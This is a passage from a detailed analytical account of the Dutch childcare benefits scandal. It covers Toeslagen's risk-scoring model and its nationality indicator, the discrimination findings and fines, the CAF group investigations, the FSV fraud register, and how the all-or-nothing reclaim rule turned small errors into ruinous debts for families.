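To correct this, Toeslagen would have had to check some applications at random, regardless of their score. A few hundred from group B would have revealed the 15%. Toeslagen apparently did some of this. The Ministerie van Financiën mentions that staff also assessed randomly selected applications over the years, but does not say how many or how much weight they had in the training. It would therefore be wrong to say that the model never received a random sample. But in its 2022 analysis, the ministry recommended random samples and control groups for the future, along with regular contact between the analysts and the reviewers, which suggests that Toeslagen's earlier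 random checks were not systematic.

The examples could also reduce an indicator's influence. According to Van Huffelen, this happened with nationality because the model received more and more examples of correct applications by people without Dutch nationality. Staff kept checking these people, as they did group A. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer added predictive value, and from the rent model after April 2019. Nationality may still have affected the outcome, because an indicator adds no predictive value if others already carry the same information, and income, debts and the age of the service number could all carry some of it.

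### A score for mistakes, used against fraud

The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect. Its scores could not distinguish mistakes from fraud because its labels did not separate them. Toeslagen's stated purpose was to correct both accidental and deliberate errors before large debts built up.

The risk that an application contains an error can be much higher than the risk that the parent cheated. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of an error. In 2013 the state secretary estimated that about 8% of the money people owed Toeslagen involved fraud or improper use. If the same share applied to errors among high scorers, the chance that a parent with that score had cheated would be around 6%. The true share among high scorers may well have been higher, but Toeslagen had no figure for it.

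The people who built the model also did not distinguish fraud from error. They included nationality partly because of the Bulgarian case, which involved organised crime, and partly because staff had noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms. A clearer form or a phone call would be the appropriate response to the second problem. The deputy National Ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After Toeslagen explained it, the deputy accepted that the selection rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in practice.

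Toeslagen later used the scores for purposes other than the monthly selection. A screening team that assessed reports of abuse included them in its assessments and could pass them on to staff working on CAF investigations. Toeslagen also used them to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other authorities, and to help decide whether to look into people whose names had come up in work on terrorist financing. For the last two purposes it kept using the scores from late 2019 until July 2020, months after the monthly selection had stopped. A high score could reflect little more than a low income, a debt and long childcare hours, but staff who saw it in a file about terrorist financing would be unlikely to read it that way.

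In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that CAF investigations did not involve the model. It did not withdraw that statement until its April 2022 letter, which also concluded that Toeslagen should not have used the model in this form. According to the Eerste Kamer study, the accounting firm PwC found in June 2023 that using the scores in partnerships with other authorities had not directly led Toeslagen to correct or stop benefits.

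### Whom the model selected

The 2022 analysis is the fullest account of the people whom Toeslagen reviewed because of the model. The ministry found about 92,000 reviews of some 79,000 people from 2014 to 2019. Around 66,000 concerned rent benefit and around 26,000 childcare benefit. The ministry could no longer retrieve the indicator values for 2014, so the characteristics below come from 2015 to 2019. They are averages unless marked otherwise, and the second column covers everyone who received childcare benefit halfway through each year.

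| | Selected childcare applicants | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

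The incomes are those of the applicant alone. For whole households the gap is wider: €20,956 against €70,426.

Based on the figures in the first row, Toeslagen selected recipients without Dutch nationality about 6.4 times as often as Dutch recipients. Those without Dutch nationality made up 21% of the selected group and 4% of all recipients, so their share of the selected group was 0.21/0.04 = 5.25 times what it would have been under random selection. The same calculation for Dutch recipients gives 0.79/0.96 = 0.82, and dividing 5.25 by 0.82 gives about 6.4. Because the ministry rounded its percentages, the true ratio could be between roughly 5.5 and 7.5.

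The absolute risk of review was smaller than that ratio may suggest. Toeslagen carried out 26,000 reviews through the model in six years, among around 583,000 recipient households, which is about 0.7% of households a year. If no family had more than one review, the yearly rate would be close to 4% for those without Dutch nationality and about 0.6% for the others.

The same calculation gives a much larger difference for partner status than for nationality. Applicants without a partner made up 77% of the selected group and 14% of all recipients, so Toeslagen selected them about twenty times as often as applicants with a partner. Public debate about the model has nonetheless been mostly about nationality.

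### What the sixfold difference does not measure

The sixfold difference in the likelihood of review does not measure the effect of the nationality indicator alone. The comparison includes everyone who received the benefit, while the model could trigger a review only when someone submitted a new application or a change. People who have recently arrived in the country or whose working hours vary submit more of these. Applicants without Dutch nationality may also have differed from Dutch applicants in income, household and debts, each of which affected the score separately.

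Better evidence on this point comes from the list that Toeslagen made for Donner's committee in November 2019. It covers the thousand highest childcare scores in one month of 2019, when the childcare model no longer used the nationality indicator. Of these applicants, 21.2% lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. The odds ratio is about 5.7, hardly lower than the 6.4 for the whole period. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since not everyone in the top thousand was reviewed, but the model could clearly produce a gap of this size without the indicator.

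Based on its own analysis, the ministry argued that changing just one indicator for a selected person would probably still have left them in the highest risk group, because the selected group differed from other recipients on so many indicators. That is plausible for people at the very top of the list, but the averages cannot show how many were just above the cut-off, where a few points decided whether they were reviewed. Toeslagen could have found out how many selections depended on nationality by recalculating old scores with only nationality changed, but the 2022 analysis does not include such a test.

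### The argument from low incomes

The ministry's main explanation for the pattern is partly that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, so an error can leave them with the largest debt. Checking these applications first makes sense if the purpose is to protect families from repayments they cannot afford.

However, this argument is an incomplete account of the model. The examples were labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and an error of €50 counted the same as one of €15,000, so a large benefit did not by itself produce a high score. The argument fits much better with a separate Toeslagen procedure, "high benefit, high risk", which selected childcare applications above a certain yearly amount.

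On average, the selected parents earned €14,948 a year and claimed childcare that would require 147 hours of work a month. That comes to about €8.50 an hour, around the Dutch minimum wage at the time. Such an application may come from a single parent in a full-time, badly paid job. It may also come from somebody who works fewer hours than the childcare would require, in which case a quick question could prevent a painful debt. These averages describe no particular family, but they suggest that the model did pick up some applications worth a second look.

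Of the thousand recipients with the highest risk scores in 2019, 82.3% had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7.3% of other recipients. Van Huffelen accepted that demography only partly explained this pattern, and did not rule out bias in how the model worked and how Toeslagen used it. Even if these selections had all been statistically sound, Toeslagen was still sending its strictest reviewers to the families least able to cope with a mistake.

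### The findings on discrimination

In 2020, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that Toeslagen's use of the nationality indicator was discriminatory. It asked whether Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were in comparable situations, whether Toeslagen treated them differently, whether this put one group at a disadvantage, and whether there was a good reason for it. It counted a greater chance of review as a disadvantage, so it did not need to know how many extra reviews the indicator had caused.

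Nationality had some connection with entitlement because of the residence requirement. But Toeslagen's justification failed because a Belgian registered in a Dutch municipality was entitled to the benefit on the same terms as a Dutch parent and still got a less favourable score. Toeslagen could have used an indicator that grouped Dutch citizens with EU citizens registered in a municipality and other foreigners with a valid permit. That indicator would have been a better guide to entitlement and would have treated nearly all lawful applicants alike.

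The authority could document the violation only from March 2016 to October 2018, because Toeslagen had kept no records of how it trained the model before then. It found discrimination by nationality but did not find racial discrimination, because there was too little evidence that Toeslagen had meant to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would.

In November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the minister of Finance €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021): €1 million for the indicator, €1 million for using nationality in investigations of organised fraud and €750,000 for storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. Because of the discrimination, the authority put the two larger fines in a higher category than usual. It also took into account that the head of the tax authority had incorrectly told it in July 2017 that Toeslagen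 did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Toeslagen's director corrected this only in April 2019. The minister did not contest the findings and admitted that the indicator had lacked a proper, objective basis.

*Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten* (2022), a preliminary study by the national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, examined how Toeslagen's methods had affected people of foreign descent. Dozens of parents had complained to the institute, as DutchNews reported in *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022). The researchers analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. In 2014 the model selected people of foreign descent for a further check eight times as often as people of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*.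 Across all forms of supervision the difference was smaller, up to a factor of two on average.

Many people of foreign descent have a Dutch passport, and the nationality indicator treated them as Dutch even if they had a second passport. For them, the difference must have come from something else in the model or in the applications. The high figure for 2014 would fit Van Huffelen's account that nationality counted most heavily in the early years. But the ministry has lost the indicator values for 2014, so it cannot test this in its own analysis.

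Like those in the 2022 analysis, these are differences in outcomes, and the institute did not treat them as final proof. Its chair, Jacobine Geel, said they gave enough reason to suspect discrimination. In law, that suspicion shifts the burden of proof, so parents who complain need no further evidence and the authorities have to show in each case that they did not discriminate. This matters greatly because parents could never have seen a scorecard. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, recall that parents who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text. Someone who receives such a file is unlikely to find out that an algorithm treated them differently, let alone bring a case.

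They also question the data protection authority's legal approach. European law normally treats a decision based openly on a protected characteristic as direct discrimination, which an organisation can justify only under a few listed exceptions. The authority instead considered whether Toeslagen had a good enough reason and whether a milder alternative existed, which is the usual test for neutral rules with unequal effects. Both approaches lead to the same outcome here, but they might not have if Toeslagen had argued better for the indicator.

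The law offers less protection against the most pronounced differences in the ministry's figures, which were by income and household. Weerts and colleagues note that the EU's equal treatment directives do not cover disadvantage based on income or social position. A parent whom Toeslagen singled out for being poor therefore had a much harder case to make than one singled out for being foreign, which the law clearly prohibits.

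## Group fraud investigations and watch lists

Toeslagen investigated the few hundred families whose case first exposed the scandal, regardless of their risk scores, because they were customers of a childminding agency it suspected of fraud. It could also select parents because their names were in a register or they received a large benefit.

### From an agency to its customers

CAF stands for *Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*, a combined team for tackling "facilitators", people who organised fraud or made it possible. Hans Blokpoel, the managing director of the tax authority, proposed the team with the head of FIOD, the authority's criminal investigation service. Staff had told them that nobody dealt with facilitators systematically.

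An investigation started with a report from a body such as a municipal health service, the police or another part of the tax authority. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the examples of childminders whose timesheets did not add up, too many children in one home, and incomplete contracts. Staff then queried a database for the addresses, incomes, children, bank accounts and benefit payments of the parents involved. From 2014 they summarised the results in an internal document called a quick scan and discussed it at a fortnightly meeting. They had no fixed policy for choosing the next step and relied mainly on experience.

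CAF could visit childminders and agencies, but it could not stop benefits itself and instead advised Toeslagen, which had that power. According to the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the English edition of *Ongekend onrecht*, CAF's childcare investigations hardly ever led to criminal proceedings, but Toeslagen often stopped the parents' benefits. The label "CAF" is confusing because Toeslagen also used it for cases that its own staff handled, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) explained to parliament.

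Until mid-2016 Toeslagen often began with a "soft stop" for all of an agency's customers. *Bijlage herbeoordelingen CAF door Commissie van Wijzen* (2020), a reassessment of old cases by the compensation organisation Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), defines this as ending a benefit from a future date before anyone has assessed the application. In its example, an official entered a soft stop for a health insurance benefit on 23 May 2014. Toeslagen sent the letter on 13 June and the benefit ended on 1 July, leaving the recipient 18 days to respond. The computer system recorded such a stop as "Citizen stops benefit", even when an official had entered it.

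The parents had to send in many documents, and Toeslagen's managers had decided in 2013 not to send reminders. Staff then applied "zero tolerance". Two missing payment receipts for a whole year, or an unsigned contract, could be enough to end the benefit.

When the Ministry of Social Affairs started a project against bad childminding agencies in early 2014, officials knew they would find mistakes, because it was already clear that 80% of agencies had no timesheets. Marcelis Boereboom, a director-general at the ministry, testified that he knew of only two ways to push a bad agency out of the system: inspection by the health service and cutting off the money through the parents. Minister Asscher testified that he had never seen reclaiming benefits as an instrument, although the project plans explicitly mentioned it.

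### CAF 11

Dadim was a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The municipal health service sent two reports about it in 2011, and in 2013 CAF began to investigate whether it was a facilitator. The team called the investigation "Hawaï", but it became known as CAF 11. Late that year, investigators made sixteen visits to childminders.

On 10 April 2014, Toeslagen's enforcement managers decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. One of these managers, who also worked for CAF, issued the order on a form that gave no reasons or insufficient ones. Investigators did not visit Dadim until late May. They then discussed the case with FIOD and the public prosecutor, and the conclusion was that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

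Toeslagen had acted against Dadim's customers more than a month before it inspected the agency's records. Even proof of fraud at the agency would not have shown which parents had taken part. The parents had to prove their own entitlement, and Toeslagen could reclaim several years of benefit if a single document was missing.

The Council of State later condemned the way Toeslagen had stopped the payments. An internal memo argued for compensation in March 2017, and the National Ombudsman published his critical report that August. But the House of Representatives found that state secretary Menno Snel and the head of the tax authority did not realise until June 2019 that officials had wrongly viewed these parents as potential fraudsters.

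UHT compared other investigations with this case using five questions from Donner's committee: whether there had been a soft stop, a broad demand for evidence, no second request, a stopped or reduced benefit, and zero tolerance. It concluded that CAF Anker, which involved 119 applicants at another childminding agency, was comparable.

### The 80/20 assumption

Senior tax officials first evaluated CAF in February 2014. Blokpoel told them that 80% of the customers in the groups his team dealt with were "bad" and 20% were "good". He later testified that he had no particular evidence for these percentages and had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer too. Peter Veld, the director-general, accepted the approach anyway. That same month, the officials lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from "serious" to "reasonable" doubt.

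*Ongekend onrecht* describes 80/20, which people sometimes treat as a rule, as an assumption about the mix of customers, and notes that no figures supported it. The Tweede Kamer, in the research question it gave the committee, described the "80/20" approach as taking the risk of pursuing *bonafide* parents who had no chance of escaping it. The committee took this to mean the group approach in general. Nothing in its account suggests that investigators had to show that 80% of an agency's customers were guilty before Toeslagen could act.

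The officials estimated that stopping the benefits of 302 parents would hit about 60 honest families, which implies that about 80% of the parents had cheated. But they assumed that the agency was guilty. Suppose that 80% of customers cheated at agencies that organised fraud, that 5% did at honest agencies, and that half of the suspected agencies were honest. If the agencies were equally large, almost six in ten of the parents affected would have done nothing wrong.

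The assumption also changed how staff looked at each file. They already saw a parent as a probable fraudster when all they knew was the name of the agency, so a missing receipt seemed to confirm their suspicion. In CAF's weekly reports, case workers considered it unlikely that parents had acted in good faith or could show that their applications were in order. The reports included the phrase "Licence to disturb". Blankestijn, the director of Toeslagen, asked for more attention to the reports' tone.

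Toeslagen had grounds to look at an agency's customers as a group, since parents could collude with a fraudulent agency, but it could have kept paying them while it checked. Veld testified that he had made it a condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected. But Toeslagen explained its decisions poorly, and its handling of objections was slow and not independent of the first assessor.

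The senior officials saw a dilemma and decided to raise it with their political leaders. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. Veld said he had told politicians several times that the good would suffer with the bad, while Eric Wiebes, the state secretary from 2014, could not remember ever hearing about the 80/20 dilemma.

### Nationality in the queries

The database queries also covered the parents' nationalities, including the second nationality of Dutch citizens. The tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that nationality could indicate how "homogeneous" a group was, since experience had shown that organised fraud could involve people from the same environment.

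Having many customers of one nationality is weak evidence that an agency is committing fraud. Parents often choose a childminder from their family or neighbourhood, so an honest agency in a neighbourhood with many Ghanaian families will have many Ghanaian customers. The template for the quick scan had a row for "culture", though staff did not fill it in.

In two cases in early 2014, Toeslagen went beyond the customers of a suspected intermediary and retrieved everyone of a particular nationality:

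- **Arena.** Tax inspectors had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They suspected that someone was exploiting Ghanaians. Toeslagen then searched for all benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit, at least forty times as many people as in the original report. The quick scan concluded that a link with the location was more likely than one with nationality. The tax authority said that it took no further action against Ghanaian applicants, but the regulator could not confirm this.
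- **Beilen.** FIOD noticed that two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again. Toeslagen retrieved all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013 (from 1 June), classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them a letter about coming to a service counter.

In July 2013 an employee also requested a monthly count of applications by nationality, to spot sudden increases. He later deleted his queries, so the regulator could not establish whether the counts were run every month or what he did with them.

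The regulator judged these uses of nationality discriminatory. It had minutes of the fortnightly meetings only for March 2018 to April 2019, and it did not find that nationality had influenced the next steps in the cases discussed in that period. An employee questioned the value of the nationality information, and staff dropped it from the quick scans in April 2018. Managers removed it from the queries on 7 June 2019. The tax authority admitted that it had gone too far.

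### FSV, the register of suspicions

The FSV register (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*) was in use from November 2013 to February 2020. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) counted half a million entries about at least 244,273 people. Some entries dated from 2000, because staff had copied them from an older system and nobody had deleted them. The figure of 270,000 in Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for 'unprecedented' GDPR violation* probably also includes business owners.

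Employees in the departments for private taxpayers, smaller businesses and benefits could add names to the watch list one by one or by importing a spreadsheet. The grounds for adding someone ranged from a tip to proven fraud. At Toeslagen, all reports of possible fraud went to one desk, where an employee chose by hand which ones to register, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021).

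Staff consulted FSV when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications. At Toeslagen they also used it to decide on fines and requests for a personal repayment plan. Whenever staff entered a new suspicion about someone, the system showed how often that person was already in the register. According to an internal assessment, one hit meant nothing but two could be a reason to investigate. FSV also contained requests for information from other authorities. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found nothing in the manual to show that the count excluded these requests, so a person could apparently get a hit merely because another authority had asked about them.

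It was much easier to add a suspicion to FSV than to clear one. When an investigation found no fraud, staff often did not record this, so the suspicion remained. According to a draft of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) report, the two tax departments did not, in principle, report the results of their investigations back to FSV. An employee who later looked up a cleared person would see the suspicion but not the outcome.

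FIOD and the tax authority's data analysts could also view the register. Authorised users could export 20,000 to 30,000 entries at a time before the system failed, according to another draft, published by the Eerste Kamer. The tax authority had no rules for these exports and did not check them afterwards.

A privacy check in April 2018 had already revealed problems with security, storage periods and the purpose of the data. A fuller assessment in November 2019 concluded that the authority should phase FSV out and, until then, delete old entries and disable exports. The authority switched it off in February 2020, weeks after journalists started asking about it.

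In April 2022 the Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the tax authority €3.7 million over its fraud blacklist. *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, published by the European Data Protection Board, lists the amounts. The largest single penalty, €1 million, was for processing the data without a legal basis. Another €750,000 was for not defining the register's purpose in advance, and €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated information. The remaining €1.2 million was for poor security, keeping the data too long and waiting more than a year to consult the internal privacy supervisor.

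### The watch list and the check on large benefits

The watch list (*toezichtlijst*), which sent every later application or change to manual review, covered about half of the people in FSV. An employee of the fraud team added the names by hand. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën did not say how many people were on the list. Half of the 244,273 people in FSV could be too high an estimate, because many were there for their tax returns and may never have received a benefit.

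Parents had to report changes in their circumstances, and the watch list made doing so risky. A listed mother who reported a new job in March, an extra nursery day in June and a lower income in October would face three reviews in one year. Each time, a reviewer could cancel the benefit over a missing document. By comparison, the model led to reviews of fewer than 1% of households a year.

The "high benefit, high risk" check (*Hoge toeslag, Hoog risico*, or HotHor) was based only on the amount of the benefit, not on suspicion. Staff were supposed to contact the parent before Toeslagen granted the benefit, to prevent a large debt later.

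It still selected poorer families more often, because they receive more for the same care. In the earlier example of a family with two children, a limit of €20,000 would select the family only if its income was low. Selecting poorer families more often is reasonable if the check is a phone call, but less so if the reviewer applies the all-or-nothing rule.

### Where the model's scores went

PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) is the most detailed account of how staff used the scores outside the monthly selection. The firm studied more than 2,300 documents and interviewed 56 employees.

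Toeslagen's screening team looked at risk scores in 41 of the 79 quick scans that PwC received, covering more than 9,000 people. In three of these scans, the scores were a factor in the decision whether to open a CAF case. The order forms for two other cases listed the scores as a reason. Toeslagen carried out one of these two cases, investigating 41 people and stopping at least one benefit for 15 of them. The tax authority's statement to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use the model to select CAF cases was therefore not entirely true.

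In three further quick scans, staff calculated a score for the childcare provider itself, partly from the scores of its customers. None of these scans led to a CAF case, but the method could have become circular. Parents with low incomes and debts would have made their nursery look suspicious, and the nursery would then have made all its customers look suspicious.

Toeslagen also took part in 73 projects in which several authorities inspected addresses together. It proposed 107 addresses at least partly because of risk scores, including 56 solely for that reason, and 454 on other grounds. Toeslagen later changed a benefit at 11 of the 107 addresses (10%) and at 31 of the 454 (7%). The scores may have been slightly better than the other criteria at finding such addresses, but the numbers are small. The authorities inspected an address only if at least two of them had selected it, and nobody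 knows how many of the 107 they visited.

PwC also found that reviewers lowered the benefit in about two thirds of the applications in the model's ordinary monthly selection and raised it in 6%. The firm concluded that Toeslagen had spared more than 60,000 people a later repayment. I would not accept that figure as it stands, because PwC counted every reduction as correct, including those that reviewers made under the all-or-nothing rule.

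The full extent of the sharing will probably remain unknown. Employees told PwC that they gave scores to colleagues who asked but refused requests from outside Toeslagen, and nobody kept a record of those requests.

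## How a small error led to full repayment and lasting debt

Once a file reached a reviewer at Toeslagen, almost everything depended on the parent's paperwork.

One mother's case from the CAF 11 investigation shows how quickly a recipient could become a debtor. *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), the interim report of Donner's committee, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, takes the dates from a court ruling. On 15 July 2014 Toeslagen wrote to her that it had too little information to establish her right to childcare benefit. It invited her to bring evidence to a tax office and said it would pay her nothing more for 2014 until it had assessed her application. She went to the office in Eindhoven six days later.

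On 21 August Toeslagen lowered her advance for the year to €7,112, the amount for January to August. In October it wrote that she had no right to the benefit because she had not sufficiently proved that she had paid for all her reported hours of childcare. On 21 November it set the advance to zero. Its separate demand for €7,111 was dated 18 November, three days before the decision it was based on.

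The CAF 11 reviewers were much more careful about missing a fault than about wrongly finding one. If the first reviewer found nothing wrong, a senior colleague checked the file again, but files in which the first reviewer found a fault did not get the same scrutiny. When a document was missing, staff did not ask for it because they feared that the parent would fabricate it. Some documents were missing only because staff had scanned them incorrectly. In early 2016, an internal evaluation acknowledged that reviewers had mainly looked for grounds to refuse each parent. The evaluation found no pattern in those grounds.

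### The letter that stopped the money

The law required Toeslagen to request the missing information first. If the parent did not reply or sent too little, Toeslagen had to send a reminder with a deadline, and it could stop the benefit only after that deadline. In some of its work processes, however, Toeslagen used a "stop-reminder letter" (*stop-rappelbrief*), which reminded parents and ended their benefit at the same time. A parent who was on holiday, or still waiting for a statement from the nursery, lost the money before the time to respond had run out.

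Many parents who did not reply fully to a request for information received no reminder. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), employees of Dienst Toeslagen examined old files, and two professors checked their method. The sample included 600 childcare cases that the model had selected. Toeslagen had requested information in 448 of them, and 221 parents had not replied fully. It had reminded 71 of these 221. Among parents selected because of a large benefit, it had reminded only 14 of 197.

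The researchers drew equal numbers of files for each outcome, so these shares do not hold for all reviews, and the differences between outcomes are more informative. Among parents who had not replied fully, six of the 88 whose benefit Toeslagen stopped had received a reminder, compared with 19 of the 27 whose benefit was reduced by a fairly small amount. Reminders may have helped some parents keep their benefit, or reviewers may have sent them mainly to people whose files already looked better.

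In 91 of 100 files in which reviewers stopped a benefit, they then also marked the parent for "deviating treatment", which had the same effect as the watch list. One purpose of the mark was to prevent parents from undoing the decision by submitting a change. The instructions were unclear about when to use it, so reviewers decided for themselves.

Accounts differ on whether selection by the model was enough to stop payments. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a human rights report on the model, says that payments were suspended immediately. The 2024 file study confirms that this happened only for new applications, since parents who reported a change kept receiving the old amount. In CAF 11, Toeslagen did stop benefits that were already being paid, but the model had not selected those parents.

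The law also allowed Toeslagen to suspend payments if the facts of an individual case gave it reason for suspicion. Its computer system could not do this, so staff revised the advance instead. For example, suppose a parent had an advance of €12,000 a year and Toeslagen had paid half of it by 1 July. Lowering the advance to €6,000 would end the payments without creating a debt, but lowering it to zero would leave the parent owing €6,000.

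### The all-or-nothing rule

Childcare benefit had many conditions that a parent could fail to meet. The parent, the childminder and the agency all had to sign the contract and every later change to it. Parents had to pay the agency by bank transfer no later than two months after the end of the year, and prove that they had paid the whole bill. They also bore the risk of mistakes by the agency or childminder.

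Under an internal guide for handling objections, a parent who had paid from January to September but not for the rest of the year had no right to benefit for any part of that year. A parent could also lose the whole year's benefit because the childcare cost less than agreed. If the contract stated an hourly price of €6.50 and the annual statement €5.90, the care did not count as having taken place under the contract.

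Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €20,000, and each leaves €500 of its own contribution unpaid. One has a low income and receives a benefit covering 90% of its costs, while the other's benefit covers 40%.

| | Low income (90%) | Higher income (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €18,000 | €8,000 |
| Benefit on the €19,500 actually paid | €17,550 | €7,800 |
| Proportional correction | €450 | €200 |
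| Reclaim under the all-or-nothing rule | €18,000 | €8,000 |

Both families repay 40 times the proportional amount, because the total cost is 40 times the unpaid part. This factor grows as the unpaid part shrinks, so with €250 unpaid it would be 80.

In one case, a parent could not prove payment of the last €296.20, about 3%, of a €9,589.20 bill for childcare in 2009. The Council of State ruled in 2016 that Toeslagen could not take the proven payments into account. According to the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, Toeslagen reduced the benefit to zero for about 2,800 people a year and reclaimed an average of €5,400. These cases made up 1% of all childcare reclaims, but 7% among parents who were studying or in a programme to return to work.

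Toeslagen could also cause the unpaid bill. If it stopped the low-income family's benefit on 1 September, the family would lose €1,500 a month and might be unable to pay the nursery. Up to €6,667 of the bill could be unpaid by the end of the year, and under the rule the family would also have to repay the €12,000 it had received from January to August. Judges ended this problem in steps between 2015 and 2019.

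### Whether the law required it

The all-or-nothing rule came from two laws. Article 1.7 of the Childcare Act bases the benefit on the hours of care and the hourly rate, and article 18 of the Awir, the general law on benefits, requires parents to supply information. The Council of State inferred from these articles that parents must show what their childcare cost. It went further and held that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit. Under article 26 of the Awir, a parent owes the entire amount to be reclaimed, and Toeslagen and the judges concluded that they could not reduce it.

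Article 26 alone would not have ruined anyone in the example. If the poorer family had kept its right to 90% of what it had paid, it would have had to repay €450 in full. It owed €18,000 instead because article 1.7 was read to mean that a parent who pays too little loses the whole benefit, which the article does not spell out. The law also does not literally require all the signatures that Toeslagen insisted on.

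Toeslagen's own practice also shows that full payment was not an absolute condition. It accepted rounding differences and, in its internal guide, told staff to judge each case individually if only a tiny part was unpaid. Officials were therefore already deciding how large a shortfall to allow.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned both readings. It held that Toeslagen could grant part of the benefit and reclaim less than the full amount, and that Toeslagen had to consider in both decisions whether the result was proportionate. The court reinterpreted the two articles, which parliament had not amended, so the text allowed the strict reading but did not require it. Individual reviewers still had little choice before the ruling, because the highest court had settled the matter.

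### From a reclaim to an unaffordable debt

Parents had six weeks to repay, but Toeslagen automatically offered them 24 equal monthly instalments. A parent who owed €18,000 would pay €750 a month. Parents who could not afford this could request a personal plan based on their ability to pay. After 24 months, the tax authority stopped actively collecting the remainder. For three more years it could still deduct the debt from supplementary benefit payments and income tax refunds, after which it made no further attempt to collect.

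Suppose the parent can spare €100 a month. Under a personal plan, she pays €2,400, and the tax authority stops pursuing most or all of the other €15,600. If officials decide that she caused the debt through intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*, or O/GS), she is not eligible for the plan and must still pay €750 a month.

Intent meant knowingly giving false information or withholding information, and gross negligence meant serious carelessness. But officials could assume either one when a parent had not supplied the requested documents. A parent missing one receipt could therefore lose the whole year's benefit and then the affordable repayment plan.

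Amnesty International reports that parents who had to repay more than €3,000 were labelled by default, without any verification, as having acted with intent or gross negligence, so that officials could decide on thousands of requests more quickly. Belastingdienst's internal memo *Versnellingsmaatregelen* (2016) ("Acceleration measures") records that about 7,000 requests for a personal payment plan were waiting on 9 February 2016, and that managers at the collection centre wanted them cleared soon. Staff had therefore worked out ways to speed up both the decision on intent or gross negligence and the calculation of what people could pay.

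The €3,000 threshold probably did not last long. According to a 2021 letter from the Belastingdienst, it applied for 12 days, and then from 23 February 2016 to 13 August 2017 officials considered the label only for debts above €10,000 per benefit per year. Donner's committee had instead reported a limit of €1,500 until 2017. Even a rule that lasted 12 days could have affected many families if officials used it to clear the backlog. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën acknowledged in December 2021 that officials had often applied the label without sufficient grounds, or too quickly once a debt exceeded a certain amount.

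The government's count of model-selected cases is consistent with such thresholds. Officials applied the label in 3,085 of 26,054 childcare cases (11.8%), but in only 612 of 66,828 rent benefit cases (0.9%). Childcare debts tend to be much larger, so they exceed any fixed amount more often. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* calls this a possible explanation. Childcare benefit also requires more documents, which gives officials more occasions to assume intent. Comparing childcare and rent debts of the same size could separate the two explanations, but the published count does not include that comparison.

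Toeslagen fined only 136 of the parents in those 26,054 childcare cases. It applied the label, which carried a similar accusation, about 23 times as often. Before imposing a fine, it had to announce its intention and offer a hearing, which took a lot of manual work.

In some cases, the tax authority also refused to cooperate with an out-of-court debt settlement because of the label. People normally have to try such a settlement before they can apply for statutory debt restructuring, according to *Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP*, a report by the government's auditors.

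If a parent missed the instalments, the tax authority sent a demand and then an enforcement order, and added the costs to the debt. It then deducted the debt from other benefits, such as those for rent and health insurance, and could later seize wages. It left the parent with the legal minimum income if the parent asked. An objection was supposed to pause collection, but the computer system restarted it after six months unless someone intervened. Donner's committee found that this had led to wrongful seizures of wages and the wrongful sale of a car, and that the authority had not corrected all of these mistakes.

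### What the debts did to families

The debts are the best-documented harm. In CAF 11, after objections and appeals, parents still had to repay something for 539 of the 790 yearly benefits Toeslagen had examined. They owed €2.9 million in total, or about €5,400 per parent per year, and many had to repay several years at once.

Evidence on the other consequences is mostly descriptive. Amnesty International uses the 2020 parliamentary inquiry and press interviews to describe unemployment, evictions, mental illness and divorce, but does not estimate how many families lost their homes or became ill.

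In *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), Statistics Netherlands (CBS) measured one possible consequence, child protection orders. A judge uses these orders to limit or end parents' authority over a child. Some of these children go into care, while others stay at home under supervision. CBS could not test placements in care separately with the data it had.

CBS could study just under 5,000 affected parents whose wrongful correction had a known start date between 2012 and 2018. It first compared their households with all other households that used childcare benefit. In the year before the correction, about 3% of the affected households had a child under a protection order, compared with less than 1% of the others. The affected households were also much poorer, with 44% in the lowest fifth of Dutch household incomes, compared with 11% of the others.

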